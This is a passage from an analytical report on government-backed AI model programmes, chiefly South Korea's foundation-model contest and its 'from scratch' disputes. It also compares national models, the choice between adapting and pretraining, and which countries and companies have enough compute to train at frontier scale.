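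The ministry answered that it had agreed the criteria with the companies and published them. It had raised the weight of usability from 10 marks to 15 after the first stage because the project was meant to produce models that people would use. That is a reasonable aim for public money, and Motif knew the rules when it competed.

Motif's complaint about the formula still has some merit. If the ministry had given the best index score the full 25 marks and scaled the others to match, Motif would have led LG by 8.5 marks instead of four. Both methods are defensible, but the ministry's choice compressed the differences on the hardest tests. The Korean agency's tests barely separated the teams, with an average only 0.35 marks below the best score. As a result, small panels of users and experts had a large influence on the outcome. It therefore matters whether the teams' names were hidden, because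 most Koreans know LG and SK Telecom far better than Motif.

Three teams remained in the contest at the end of September. Each was due to receive about 1,000 B200s for the last stage, and the ministry planned to pick two winners early in 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon questioned whether the contest's assessment system, from a year and a half earlier, was still valid when AI changed every three to six months. He promised to complete the final round, while the ministry considered a separate programme for more advanced models.

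### Other models trained from scratch

Smaller programmes have also produced working models. The table gives the developers' published training details. The MMLU scores come from Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who gave all the models the same test. MMLU offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Developer | Chips | Parameters | Tokens | Release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
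| Apertus 70B | ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, Switzerland | Up to 4,096 GH200s | 70 billion | 15 trillion | September 2025 | MMLU 69.6% |
| K2 | MBZUAI and partners, UAE | 480 A100s | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | May 2024 | MMLU 65.7% |
| EuroLLM-9B | European research consortium | 400 H100s | 9 billion | 4 trillion | December 2024 | MMLU 58.4% |
| Salamandra 7B | Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Spain | 512 H100s | 7 billion | 12.9 trillion | October 2024 | MMLU 52.4% |
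| Minerva 7B | Sapienza University of Rome, Italy | A100s | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | November 2024 | MMLU 30.7% |
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam AI, India | Allocation of 4,096 H100s | 105 billion | 12 trillion | February 2026 | Not in this comparison |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom, South Korea | 512 B200s | 688 billion (33 billion active) | 8.2 trillion | 2026 | 35 on the Artificial Analysis index |

K2 comes from a group led by MBZUAI, a state-backed AI university in Abu Dhabi. Training it took 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP by the standard formula, about a twelfth of the computing power used for Apertus 70B. Yet K2 did better than Apertus in school mathematics (84.8% against 77.6%) and programming (56.2% against 47.0%). Apertus was well ahead on the multilingual knowledge test (62.7% against 49.8%). Each model was stronger in the areas its developers had concentrated on.

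The EuroLLM and Salamandra teams both used MareNostrum 5, a public supercomputer in Barcelona. Although Salamandra used two to three times as much pretraining compute, EuroLLM scored higher on MMLU and answered 62.9% of the school mathematics questions correctly, compared with 22.7% for Salamandra. However, EuroLLM is slightly larger, and the two teams fine-tuned their models differently, which can change mathematics results a lot.

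In April 2025, India's government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national model and gave it subsidised use of 4,096 H100s for six months. If all the chips were available throughout, that was about 18 million GPU-hours, three times the main Apertus run. Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026. Pretraining the larger one would have taken 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP if every parameter had been active for every token, which is less than half of what the allocation could provide at 30% utilisation. The real figure is much lower because the model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. If the chips arrived on time, Sarvam therefore had plenty of compute left for experiments.

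### Programmes with little to show for their chips

The table makes public programmes look more successful than they are, because teams that finish a model publish a technical report, whereas those that give up rarely publish anything. The number of public programmes that set out to pretrain a model and failed is therefore unknown.

Some finished models were close to failures. Minerva scored 30.7% on MMLU, only slightly better than guessing, and answered 13.6% of the school mathematics questions correctly. It may have been useful for its main purpose, which was to study a model trained on a large share of Italian text, but as an assistant it was far behind free models of the same size. Poro, a 34-billion-parameter model trained on the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, scored 44.3% on MMLU before fine-tuning. SmolLM3, a fully open model with only 3 billion parameters, later scored 59.7%.

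Data can delay a project longer than chips do. In 2023 the Dutch government gave €13.5 million to GPT-NL, a project by the research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, which runs the national supercomputer Snellius. The partners wanted to use only text they had clear permission to use, and did not begin the main training run until mid-2025. The Apertus team avoided most of this work by filtering public collections of web text. It could start training within a few months, but had to rely on website owners' opt-outs instead of their consent.

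Staff and software are harder to measure, but the Swiss case suggests how much they matter. CSCS engineers had to write new GPU code when one part of the model's design would not run at scale. Without these engineers, Alps would have produced much less with the same chips. Ordinary queue rules could have reduced output similarly, because a job that waited two days after every interruption would have spent more time in the queue than in training.

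South Korea's program was wasteful in a different way. It first supported five teams, then replaced one of those it had eliminated, and eventually dropped Motif, the team with the highest index score. The eliminated teams keep their models and experience, so the chip time was not entirely lost, but Motif must now find other chips to continue at the same scale. The government might have preserved more of what it had paid for by giving the technically strongest team a smaller allocation after elimination.

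### How far are these models from the best?

Apertus was probably about two years behind the best American models in general ability when it came out, according to Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy. Artificialy is a Swiss company that uses Apertus, so it has reason to judge the model generously. The gap is smaller in translation, where the company often prefers Apertus to other models.

On the Artificial Analysis index, South Korea's three remaining teams were well short of the government's target of 95% of the leading model's performance. The leading model in August 2026 scored at least 47, Motif's score, so Upstage reached at most 79% of the leader's score, SK Telecom 74% and LG 66%. Motif would have met the target only if the leader had scored below 50. The ministry can measure performance on other tests, and index points are not equal steps in ability, but a gap this large is hard to attribute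 to the choice of test.

The ministry nevertheless said that the gap with the world's best models had narrowed since the first stage, strengthening South Korea's position as the third AI power after the US and China. Motif 3, its best evidence for that claim, scored ten points higher than the top model from the teams still in the contest.

Whether this gap counts as failure depends on the goal. "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies," said Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, in the announcement from ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026). Ticino can use it to translate confidential documents on machines it trusts, even though better models exist. South Korea promised a model almost as good as the world's best, and needs a much larger improvement from its last stage to deliver one. About 230 extra chips per team are unlikely to be enough alone, because the number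 of chips explained little of the results in the previous round.

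## What makes a model domestic

Naver Cloud lost its place in South Korea's contest in January 2026 even though its model had passed the performance tests. The science ministry ruled that the model was not independently Korean, because parts of it came from the Chinese company Alibaba. Naver is a Korean company and had pretrained the main text model itself, so the ruling depended on what "Korean" meant. At least five questions can decide whether a model is domestic:

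1. Who trained it?
2. Where did the training take place?
3. Whose chips did the developers use?
4. Did they start from random parameters or from somebody else's model?
5. Who may change the finished model and run it?

The answers often conflict. The details below on TAIDE and Falcon come from Chavez's *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (2024), and those on A.X K1 come from CNAS.

| Model | Trained by | Machine | Starting parameters | Who may change and run it |
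|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Federal universities and CSCS | State-owned, in Lugano | Random | Anyone |
| TAIDE (Taiwan) | Government project | Taiwan's national computing centre | Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Anyone who accepts Meta's licence terms |
| Falcon (UAE) | Emirati developers | Amazon's cloud | Random | Anyone, as an open model |
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | SK Telecom and partners | Chips that SK Telecom procured itself | Random | Anyone, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence |

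The UAE pretrained its own model on an American company's machines, while Taiwan used its own machines to adapt an American model. Both countries could call their models domestic. All four models depended on Nvidia chips, which affects how much control a country has over its hardware.

Official labels rarely make clear which of these questions a government has in mind. In January 2026, MBZUAI (2026) announced K2 Think V2 as the UAE's "fully sovereign" reasoning system. The model builds on the university's own base model, but the American chip company Cerebras was a partner in the announcement.

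A domestic developer can also restrict how users in its own country use a model. Naver's licence allows commercial use only under certain conditions, and Upstage released Solar Open 2 under its own licence. A Korean hospital has as much reason to read these terms carefully as it would Alibaba's.

### The accusation against Upstage

The Korean ministry's call for proposals defined an independent model as one that a domestic team had developed from design through pretraining. A fine-tuned foreign model did not qualify, according to the Korean news site Digital Today. The model also had to be free of licensing problems with other companies' models.

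On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, accused Upstage of breaking this rule. He claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. His evidence, KoreaTechDesk reported, was a 96.8% "cosine similarity" between the two models' layer-normalisation parameters, which rescale the values that pass through each layer of the network.

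Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If all the numbers are positive and fairly close together, almost any two lists will score near 1, as the heights in centimetres of two unrelated groups of adults would. Correlation is a better test because it subtracts each list's average before checking whether the numbers rise and fall together.

The next day, Upstage responded by showing its training logs and intermediate versions of the model to about 70 industry and government officials. Chief executive Kim Sung-hoon also said that Solar shared only 41% of its token vocabulary with the other model, whereas related models usually share more than 70%, according to Digital Today.

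Ko apologised, and his company repeated the analysis with correlations. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* includes two useful comparisons: INTELLECT-3, which its developers fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's unrelated Phi-3.5-MoE. These are the results for the most similar layer in each pair:

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |
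| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and Phi | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM and Phi | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By this measure, Solar was no closer to GLM than to Microsoft's model. Sionic AI cautions that the parameters it compared make up less than 0.0002% of Solar, too few to establish where a model came from. Still, the result and the training logs together undermine most of the original accusation.

SK Telecom faced the milder charge that A.X K1 resembled a DeepSeek model. According to Digital Today, the company replied that the similarity was in the code for running the model. Reusing another company's code or model design doesn't transfer anything its model has learned. The ministry's experts criticised how both Upstage and SK Telecom had credited their sources, but didn't consider this a reason to fail them.

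### What Naver had reused

The case against Naver was much stronger. Its model processed images with a vision encoder, a component that converts a picture into numbers the language model can handle. Critics found that the encoder's parameters closely matched those of Alibaba's Qwen, and this time the correlation was high too. Naver confirmed it had used Alibaba's encoder.

Naver compared the encoder to an optic nerve that only passes signals to the brain, and said it could replace the encoder with one of its own. In The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*, critics replied that the encoder also picks out what is important in an image, and therefore does some of the brain's work. Industry sources estimated that the encoder makes up about 12% of the model's parameters.

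Accounts differ on what Naver did with the encoder afterwards. At the ministry's briefing, translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), officials said Naver had left the parameters "frozen", meaning it had not trained them further. But Naver's technical report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), states that Naver kept training the vision encoder throughout the model's training so that it could recognise Korean landmarks and dense Korean text. The ministry's description better fits other parts of a smaller Naver model. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a frozen audio encoder, built from OpenAI's Whisper, and a frozen component that turns images into tokens.

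This discrepancy probably made no difference to the result. The ministry allowed teams to use open-source technology, but at a minimum they had to reset the parameters and train them again themselves. A team that trained Alibaba's encoder further would still have failed this condition, because it would have started with parameters Alibaba had trained. In the contest, "from scratch" therefore referred to the starting values of the parameters, and a team could borrow a design.

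The ministry announced this condition very late. About a week before the decision, an official had told The Asia Business Daily that the ministry had no specific criteria for "from scratch" and that no global standard existed. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung later said the guidelines and information sessions had explained the idea, and that Naver had not asked about its encoders. The ministry ignored Naver's explanation because it arrived after the evaluation had begun, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026).

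The decision was a fair reading of a call that required domestic pretraining. But the call did not make clear whether an attached encoder counted as part of the model, and the ministry more or less conceded this when it promised graded scores for how much training each team had done itself. Digital Today reported that companies were still waiting for detailed criteria after work on the second round had started.

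Resetting the parameters does not remove every foreign influence. Naver adapted an open-source tokeniser (software that splits text into tokens) designed mainly for English. It also fine-tuned a small Qwen model to grade Korean documents, and used the grades to decide which ones to train on. A rule against such help would probably disqualify most modern models, so it is practical to define a domestic model by its parameters.

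Naver did not try to re-enter the contest. By June 2026 it had built its own vision encoder, according to Naver's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026). The strict rule may have encouraged Naver to build it, although the company said in January that it already had suitable technology.

### How many national models start from a foreign one

South Korea's rule would exclude many other governments' models. Of about 63 model projects in the CNAS index, 25 disclose which existing model they build on, and 14 of those use Meta's Llama. The next most common choices are models from Mistral (a French company), Google and Alibaba. A project can be counted under more than one base model.

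CNAS also counts 21 projects that train from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. If no project belongs to both groups, the starting point of about 17 others is unknown. Adaptation is therefore common, but its exact share is unclear from these figures.

Korean developers outside government programmes have moved towards Chinese models. The think tank Rockbridge Network Korea examined 1,845 models that Korean accounts published on the sharing site Hugging Face between January and August 2026. *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (Lee, 2026) reports that 49.3% were built on Chinese models, 35.9% on American ones and 14.9% on Korean ones. The Chinese share was 1.2% in 2023. These figures count uploads, many of them small experiments, so they are a better guide to what developers find convenient than to what the public uses.

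Even security projects with state backing use Chinese models. Japan's research funding agency NEDO lists a project by the company Asilla to further train Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on security-camera footage (*独自映像データを活用した防犯ドメイン特化VLM基盤モデルの研究開発*). Asilla has eight million recordings of unusual events, which Alibaba presumably lacks, and would gain little by first teaching a new model basic language.

### How Singapore adapted Llama

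Singapore has both trained a model from scratch and built on foreign ones. Its government launched SEA-LION in 2023, with a budget of about $52 million, to produce models for 11 Southeast Asian languages. The team trained the first version from scratch on 980 billion tokens, with up to 7 billion parameters. It built the second version on Llama 3 8B and the third, in November 2024, on Google's Gemma 2.

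The team trained the second version in two further stages. In the first, continued pretraining, the model kept predicting the next token, but on text in Southeast Asian languages. Each wrong prediction adjusted the parameters slightly, so the model learned local vocabulary, grammar and facts while keeping much of what it had learned from Meta's data. In the second stage, instruction tuning, the team trained the model on example requests and good answers so that it would respond usefully in those languages.

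Building on an existing model is attractive because it takes much less compute. By the standard formula, pretraining Singapore's largest first-version model took about 4.1 × 10²² FLOP. Meta used about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, 17 times as much, to train Llama 3 8B, which Singapore got for free. Continued pretraining of Llama 3 8B on, say, 50 billion tokens of local text would take 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a three-hundredth of Meta's total. Four H100s could do it in a little over three weeks at 30% utilisation.

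Adaptation also has technical limits. A model can lose some of its earlier knowledge as it is trained on new material, so developers usually mix in some text like that used in the original training. The adapted model also inherits a tokeniser that may suit the local language badly. Naver's report finds that an OpenAI tokeniser fits 1.56 characters of general Korean text into each token, while Naver's modified one fits 2.15. The same document therefore takes 27% fewer tokens, which reduces the computing power needed both in training and each time somebody uses the model. A team can change an existing model's tokeniser, but must then train the model on the new tokens.

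Chavez reports that the second version of SEA-LION generally outperformed other open models in Southeast Asian languages. The first version had already beaten GPT-4 at judging the emotional tone of text in these languages, although GPT-4 was far better overall. These results support adaptation as a way to get a good regional model. They don't show how much the local text helped, which would require testing Llama 3 8B before and after the extra training.

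### The case for adapting, and the replies

Korean critics ask why the country doesn't just use American or Chinese models. *독파모와 프런티어 AI를 계속 가져가야 하는 다섯 가지 이유* (이승현, 2026), a column defending the national project, summarizes their argument that American models perform better, Chinese open-weight ones are cheaper, and ChatGPT already had 23.45 million monthly users in South Korea in April 2026. Llama 3.3 beat the Swiss model Apertus even on questions about Switzerland, which gives the critics some support.

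Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, makes a more careful version of the argument in Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. He argues that control matters more than origin, and sees no need to insist on training from scratch if a country has the right to modify a model and run it independently.

This argument is convincing for most public services. A ministry that wants to summarise confidential letters in Korean needs a capable model that runs on machines it trusts, and an adapted open-weight model can meet that need. About 80% of the 102 small and medium-sized companies in the Rockbridge survey worried about data leaks from Chinese models. The risk depends mostly on where the model runs, because a company that runs Qwen on its own servers does not have to send its documents to Alibaba.

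Park (2026) reports in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* that fear of losing access to foreign systems has also pushed the Korean government towards models it controls, particularly for defending critical infrastructure. The risk of losing access is a strong argument against depending on a closed model that a foreign company can withdraw, but a weaker one against a foreign model whose parameters are already on a Korean server.

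Supporters of domestic pretraining reply that the right to use a foreign model may not last. An industry official quoted by Lee warns of sudden licence changes and of sanctions on models from a particular country. A new licence normally applies to new versions, so developers can usually keep using the copy they have under the old terms. Sanctions are more dangerous because a government could also forbid its companies to use existing copies. And if Alibaba or Meta stopped releasing parameters, everybody who builds on their models would have only the older versions to work from.

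Users of a foreign model also can't normally check what it learned from. Upstage built its 2023 Solar model on Mistral 7B, and Mistral has disclosed nothing about that model's training data, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Solar*. This makes it hard to prove compliance with privacy or copyright rules. The data can also carry political assumptions into the model. A model from Taiwan's national academy once gave 1 October, China's national day, as the date of National Day. Its developers blamed unexpected uses and the model's tendency to invent answers, but Chavez thinks Chinese training data probably contributed.

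Pretraining a model domestically lets a team choose the training data, but so does picking a better-documented base model, as AI Singapore did with Apertus. An adapted Apertus might be enough for a government that is mainly worried about unknown data and can accept a weaker model.

The loss of skill is a harder objection to answer. Engineers who only adapt models don't learn to keep thousands of chips working together for months, as the Swiss team had to, and they could not quickly replace a foreign base model that became unavailable. The Korean ministry wanted developers who could build and improve a model "at any time", whatever happened abroad, and no adapted model meets that need. But a country that starts with adaptation can still pretrain its own model later. Upstage moved from Mistral's parameters to its own in about two years.

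A country may be able to maintain its pretraining skills without training a very large model. A university with 500 H100s could pretrain a model the size of the smaller Apertus, and its engineers would practise most of the steps needed for a larger one, though they wouldn't encounter the networking problems that appear only with thousands of chips. The country could meanwhile adapt the best foreign models for everyday use.

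A shift in South Korea's aims makes this choice more pressing. In October 2026, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament that the government wanted to bring the contest's models closer to the open-weight models used worldwide (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Korean companies can already download those models for free. If the winners only match them, the public money will have bought skill, known training data and protection against losing access, but not a more capable assistant.

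## Which countries can build at frontier scale

By October 2026 the South Korean government doubted that its contest alone could produce a model to rival the world's best. It announced a separate "frontier AI" programme, in which it plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Companies in the contest had told the science ministry that they could not compete at that level without such a programme. Whether the programme is large enough depends on the size of the leading companies' training runs, which keep growing.

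### How large a frontier training run is

Frontier scale here means training compute within about a factor of ten of the largest run known at the time. In December 2026, the largest known run was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Our World in Data's chart of Epoch AI's model database. A run therefore needed at least 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to count as frontier scale, about 14 times as much as the larger Apertus model used and 47 times as much as A.X K1 used.

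Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4–6). The largest known training run has grown more slowly recently, from about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, to 1.9 times that for GPT-6 Astra 14 months later. Growth may have slowed, or a company may have trained something larger without publishing enough for an estimate. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. The seven largest known runs all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic is probably missing because there is too little data on its runs, rather than because they are small.

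Reaching the threshold of 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 30% utilisation takes about 41,000 H100s. Matching GPT-6 Astra in the same time would take about 407,000. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs and plans to bring 400,000 online. If the next training run uses all 400,000, the record for training compute could soon rise about fourfold.

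A developer with few chips can't make up for the shortage by training for years. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because chips and methods improve so fast that a developer who starts later can overtake one who started earlier.

A laboratory also needs chips for experiments. Final training runs took 10–23% of research computing at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. At those rates, a laboratory that trains one model of threshold size a year would need 45,000–105,000 H100-equivalents running all year, not counting the chips needed to serve users.

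### Who uses and owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five leading developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
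| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI is fairly firm because the company disclosed the electrical power of its data centres, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are much less certain because Epoch AI has to estimate the laboratories' share of their parent companies' chips. Those companies own very large numbers of chips but also use them for advertising, recommendations and, at Google, cloud customers. OpenAI's estimated lead over Google DeepMind could therefore easily be an error.

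All five belong to American companies, and even SpaceXAI had 15 times the capacity needed for a threshold-size run. Yet together they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest goes to smaller developers, to running open-weight models, and to other AI such as image generators and recommendation systems.

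Ownership is more concentrated. Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity, so a developer can evidently reach the frontier without its own data centres, but only if it can pay for very large, long-term contracts.

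### The shift from public to private machines

Governments used to own the largest machines suited to AI. In 2019 the largest was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, with 27,648 Nvidia V100s and hardware worth about $200 million in 2025 prices. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and hardware worth about $7 billion. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the public share of computing power fell from about 60% to about 15% over the same period. By then companies owned about 80%, and the rest fell into a mixed category that includes private projects with more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

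The exact shares are uncertain because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. This bias probably makes the shift look smaller than it was.

The performance of the leading public systems rose 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for private ones. At those rates, the largest public machine's performance relative to the largest private one halves every two years. In March 2025, El Capitan, the largest known public machine, had 22% of the performance of Colossus, the private leader. If both trends continued, the largest public machine would have about 11% of the private leader's performance by early 2027.

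A few companies own most of what people call American computing power, so the US government would have to rent or commandeer chips to train a frontier-scale model soon.

### Why counts by country disagree

Estimates of the American and Chinese shares vary widely because they count different things. The table compares Pilz and colleagues' sample, Epoch AI's chip-sales data, the data-centre survey by Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, and the model counts in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*:

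| What is counted | Source | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, by location, March 2025 | Pilz and colleagues | 75% | 15% |
| AI chips sold, by owner, end of 2025 | Epoch AI | At least 71% | Just over 5% |
| Power capacity of data centres of all kinds, by location, end of 2026 | Everlyn and colleagues | 56 GW (about 50%) | Over 24 GW (about 22%) |
| Known large AI models, by developer's country, 2025 | Epoch AI | Over 50% | About 25% |

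The often-quoted claim that the US and China hold 90% of the world's AI computing power comes from adding the two percentages in the top row, which are based on a sample covering only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Pilz and colleagues checked their country shares against other data and consider them broadly representative, but warn that adding a single machine can change the distribution. China's share in the sample reached about 40% in early 2022, and they don't know whether that reflected its actual share.

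Several differences help explain why China has 15% in one count and 5% in the other. The sample behind the 15% figure ends in March 2025, and American companies bought huge numbers of chips during the rest of that year. It also assigns machines to the country they are in, so a Microsoft data centre in Sweden counts as Swedish, whereas the sales data count it as American. Finally, the 15% figure is based on 16-bit speeds. When Pilz and colleagues convert the same machines to H100-equivalents, using the lowest precision each chip supports, the US has 850,000, China 110,000 and the EU 50,000, so China's share is at most 11%.

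Epoch AI's sales data leave out smuggled and rented chips, and the rented ones are probably the bigger omission. ServerNews (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, relays a *South China Morning Post* report that China was renting the equivalent of about a million H100s from foreign clouds in 2026. Chinese companies owned about 5% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, which is also about a million. Renting may therefore have doubled the computing power available to them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that nobody can measure rented computing power properly until cloud companies have to identify their customers.

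Power capacity is the least useful of these measures for judging who can train a large model, because most data centres were not built for AI and may contain few accelerators. Published estimates of China's capacity also differ by a factor of 15. Counts of models can mislead too, because they credit a country with work that its residents may have done on foreign machines. The UK had 41 large models, nearly as many as the EU's 45, probably because Google DeepMind is based in London, although DeepMind's chips are mostly elsewhere.

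Chip sales data, adjusted for rented chips, are probably the best guide to who can build at frontier scale. By that measure, American companies are far ahead and Chinese companies are a distant second.

### National plans in the same unit

Governments announce their plans in chips, money or gigawatts, which makes the plans hard to compare. South Korea's programme includes 800 billion won for training data and 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. That sum works out to 390 million won per chip, nearly twice as much as in the government's 2026 order, although it may also cover networks and buildings.

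Converting Rubins into H100-equivalents takes some guesswork. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's chips to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's on paper in 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100, so a Rubin would equal almost 9 H100s. That is probably too high for training, because the comparison seems to use 4-bit arithmetic, which is mainly useful for inference. A more cautious figure is 3.9 H100s per chip, the average for all the chips Nvidia is making in 2026, many of which are slower Blackwells. These two figures put the Korean order at 39,000–88,000 H100-equivalents.

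The EU requires at least 100,000 advanced chips at each gigafactory but doesn't specify the model. If they were B300s, worth about 2.5 H100s each, one site would have 250,000 H100-equivalents. That is between half and all of the computing power the EU probably had in March 2025, if Pilz and colleagues' sample covered 10–20% of it.

In 2025, Epoch AI very roughly estimated that the one-gigawatt Stargate site in the UAE would have the computing power of 2.5 million H100 chips, assuming more efficient chips by 2029. With the mix of chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, a gigawatt would support only about 900,000 H100-equivalents.

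The last column of the table gives the largest training run each site could complete in 90 days at 30% utilisation, as a percentage of GPT-6 Astra's training run. Anything above 10% was frontier scale in late 2026.

| Site | Available | H100-equivalents | Largest run, relative to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's frontier programme | From March 2027 | 39,000–88,000 | 10–22% |
| Huawei Horinger, China | Now | 81,000 | 20% |
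| One EU gigafactory, with B300s | Mid-2028 | 250,000 | 61% |
| Stargate UAE | About 2029 | 0.9–2.5 million | 2–6 times |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2, US | Now | About 1.1 million | Nearly 3 times |

All of these sites would be large enough by the standard of late 2026, but most of them don't exist yet. If record runs grow fivefold a year, the threshold will be about 205,000 H100-equivalents by autumn 2027, far more than South Korea has planned. If they grow only as fast as they did between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, the threshold will be about 70,000, which South Korea's planned chips might just reach. OpenAI's plans for 400,000 GPUs suggest the faster rate.

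The Korean government requires companies to match its investment with private money, which could double the number of chips and would considerably improve the odds. It may also set up a special company to pool several developers' resources, whereas the contest divides the chips among them. But Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different", and urged the government to define its goal. Ryu has named the leading Chinese open-weight models as the target. Catching them is more realistic than catching OpenAI, though they are improving too.

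A gigafactory faces the same problem a year later, in autumn 2028, when the threshold could be anywhere from 120,000 to one million H100-equivalents, depending on how fast it grows. A site with B300s would be well above the low end of that range but far short of the high end, even if its operator gave the whole site to one developer. That seems unlikely when many paying customers want access.

The UAE site should be large enough for frontier-scale training for some time, but OpenAI is its listed user. Having the site in Abu Dhabi will not by itself enable an Emirati laboratory to train a model at that scale.

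Private projects could do more than public ones to change which countries can build at frontier scale. Epoch AI's 2025 list of planned sites includes one-gigawatt campuses in France and India, each equivalent to more than a million H100s, and a three-gigawatt campus in South Korea. These were early plans, and some will probably shrink or never open.

### What satellite images show at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres and runs on Chinese-designed chips. Huawei doesn't publish its capacity, so Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated it from satellite images:

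1. They counted and measured the cooling units on each roof. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI servers, and the units could remove the heat from about 286 megawatts of computer equipment.
2. They looked for signs of use, such as water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured streaks that moving fans leave in the images. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running.
3. They worked out which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.
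4. They converted these to H100-equivalents, at about 0.76 for each 910C.

Horinger's estimated capacity is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. The researchers found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

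Horinger is nevertheless large enough, in theory, for a frontier-scale run. In 90 days, it could complete a run of 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% utilisation, and would just about reach the threshold at 15%. This assumes Huawei could clear the site of its other users and keep over 100,000 chips working together. Horinger also probably won't stay above the threshold for long, since Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects only 141,000 H100-equivalents there by early 2028.

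### Does computing power decide who can build?

Chinese laboratories are the best evidence that a country can build good models without having the most chips. At the end of 2025, all Chinese companies together owned fewer H100-equivalents than Anthropic alone was using. Yet Everlyn and colleagues place China "at the frontier of the global model race", citing the recent open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes the American lead as growing from 3–6 months to nine, though these figures are a commentator's judgement rather than a measurement.

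A lag of several months can reflect a large gap in hardware. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a laboratory with half the leader's compute is about five months behind on that measure, and one with a tenth is about 17 months behind. Still, Chinese laboratories seem to do better than their share of the world's chips would suggest.

They also had help that the chip ownership figures don't count. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 prompted a US agency to map how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas. Some laboratories also trained on the outputs of American models. Their success is therefore good evidence that a developer doesn't have to own its chips or be based in the country with the most chips, but much weaker evidence that it can train without access to tens of thousands of them.

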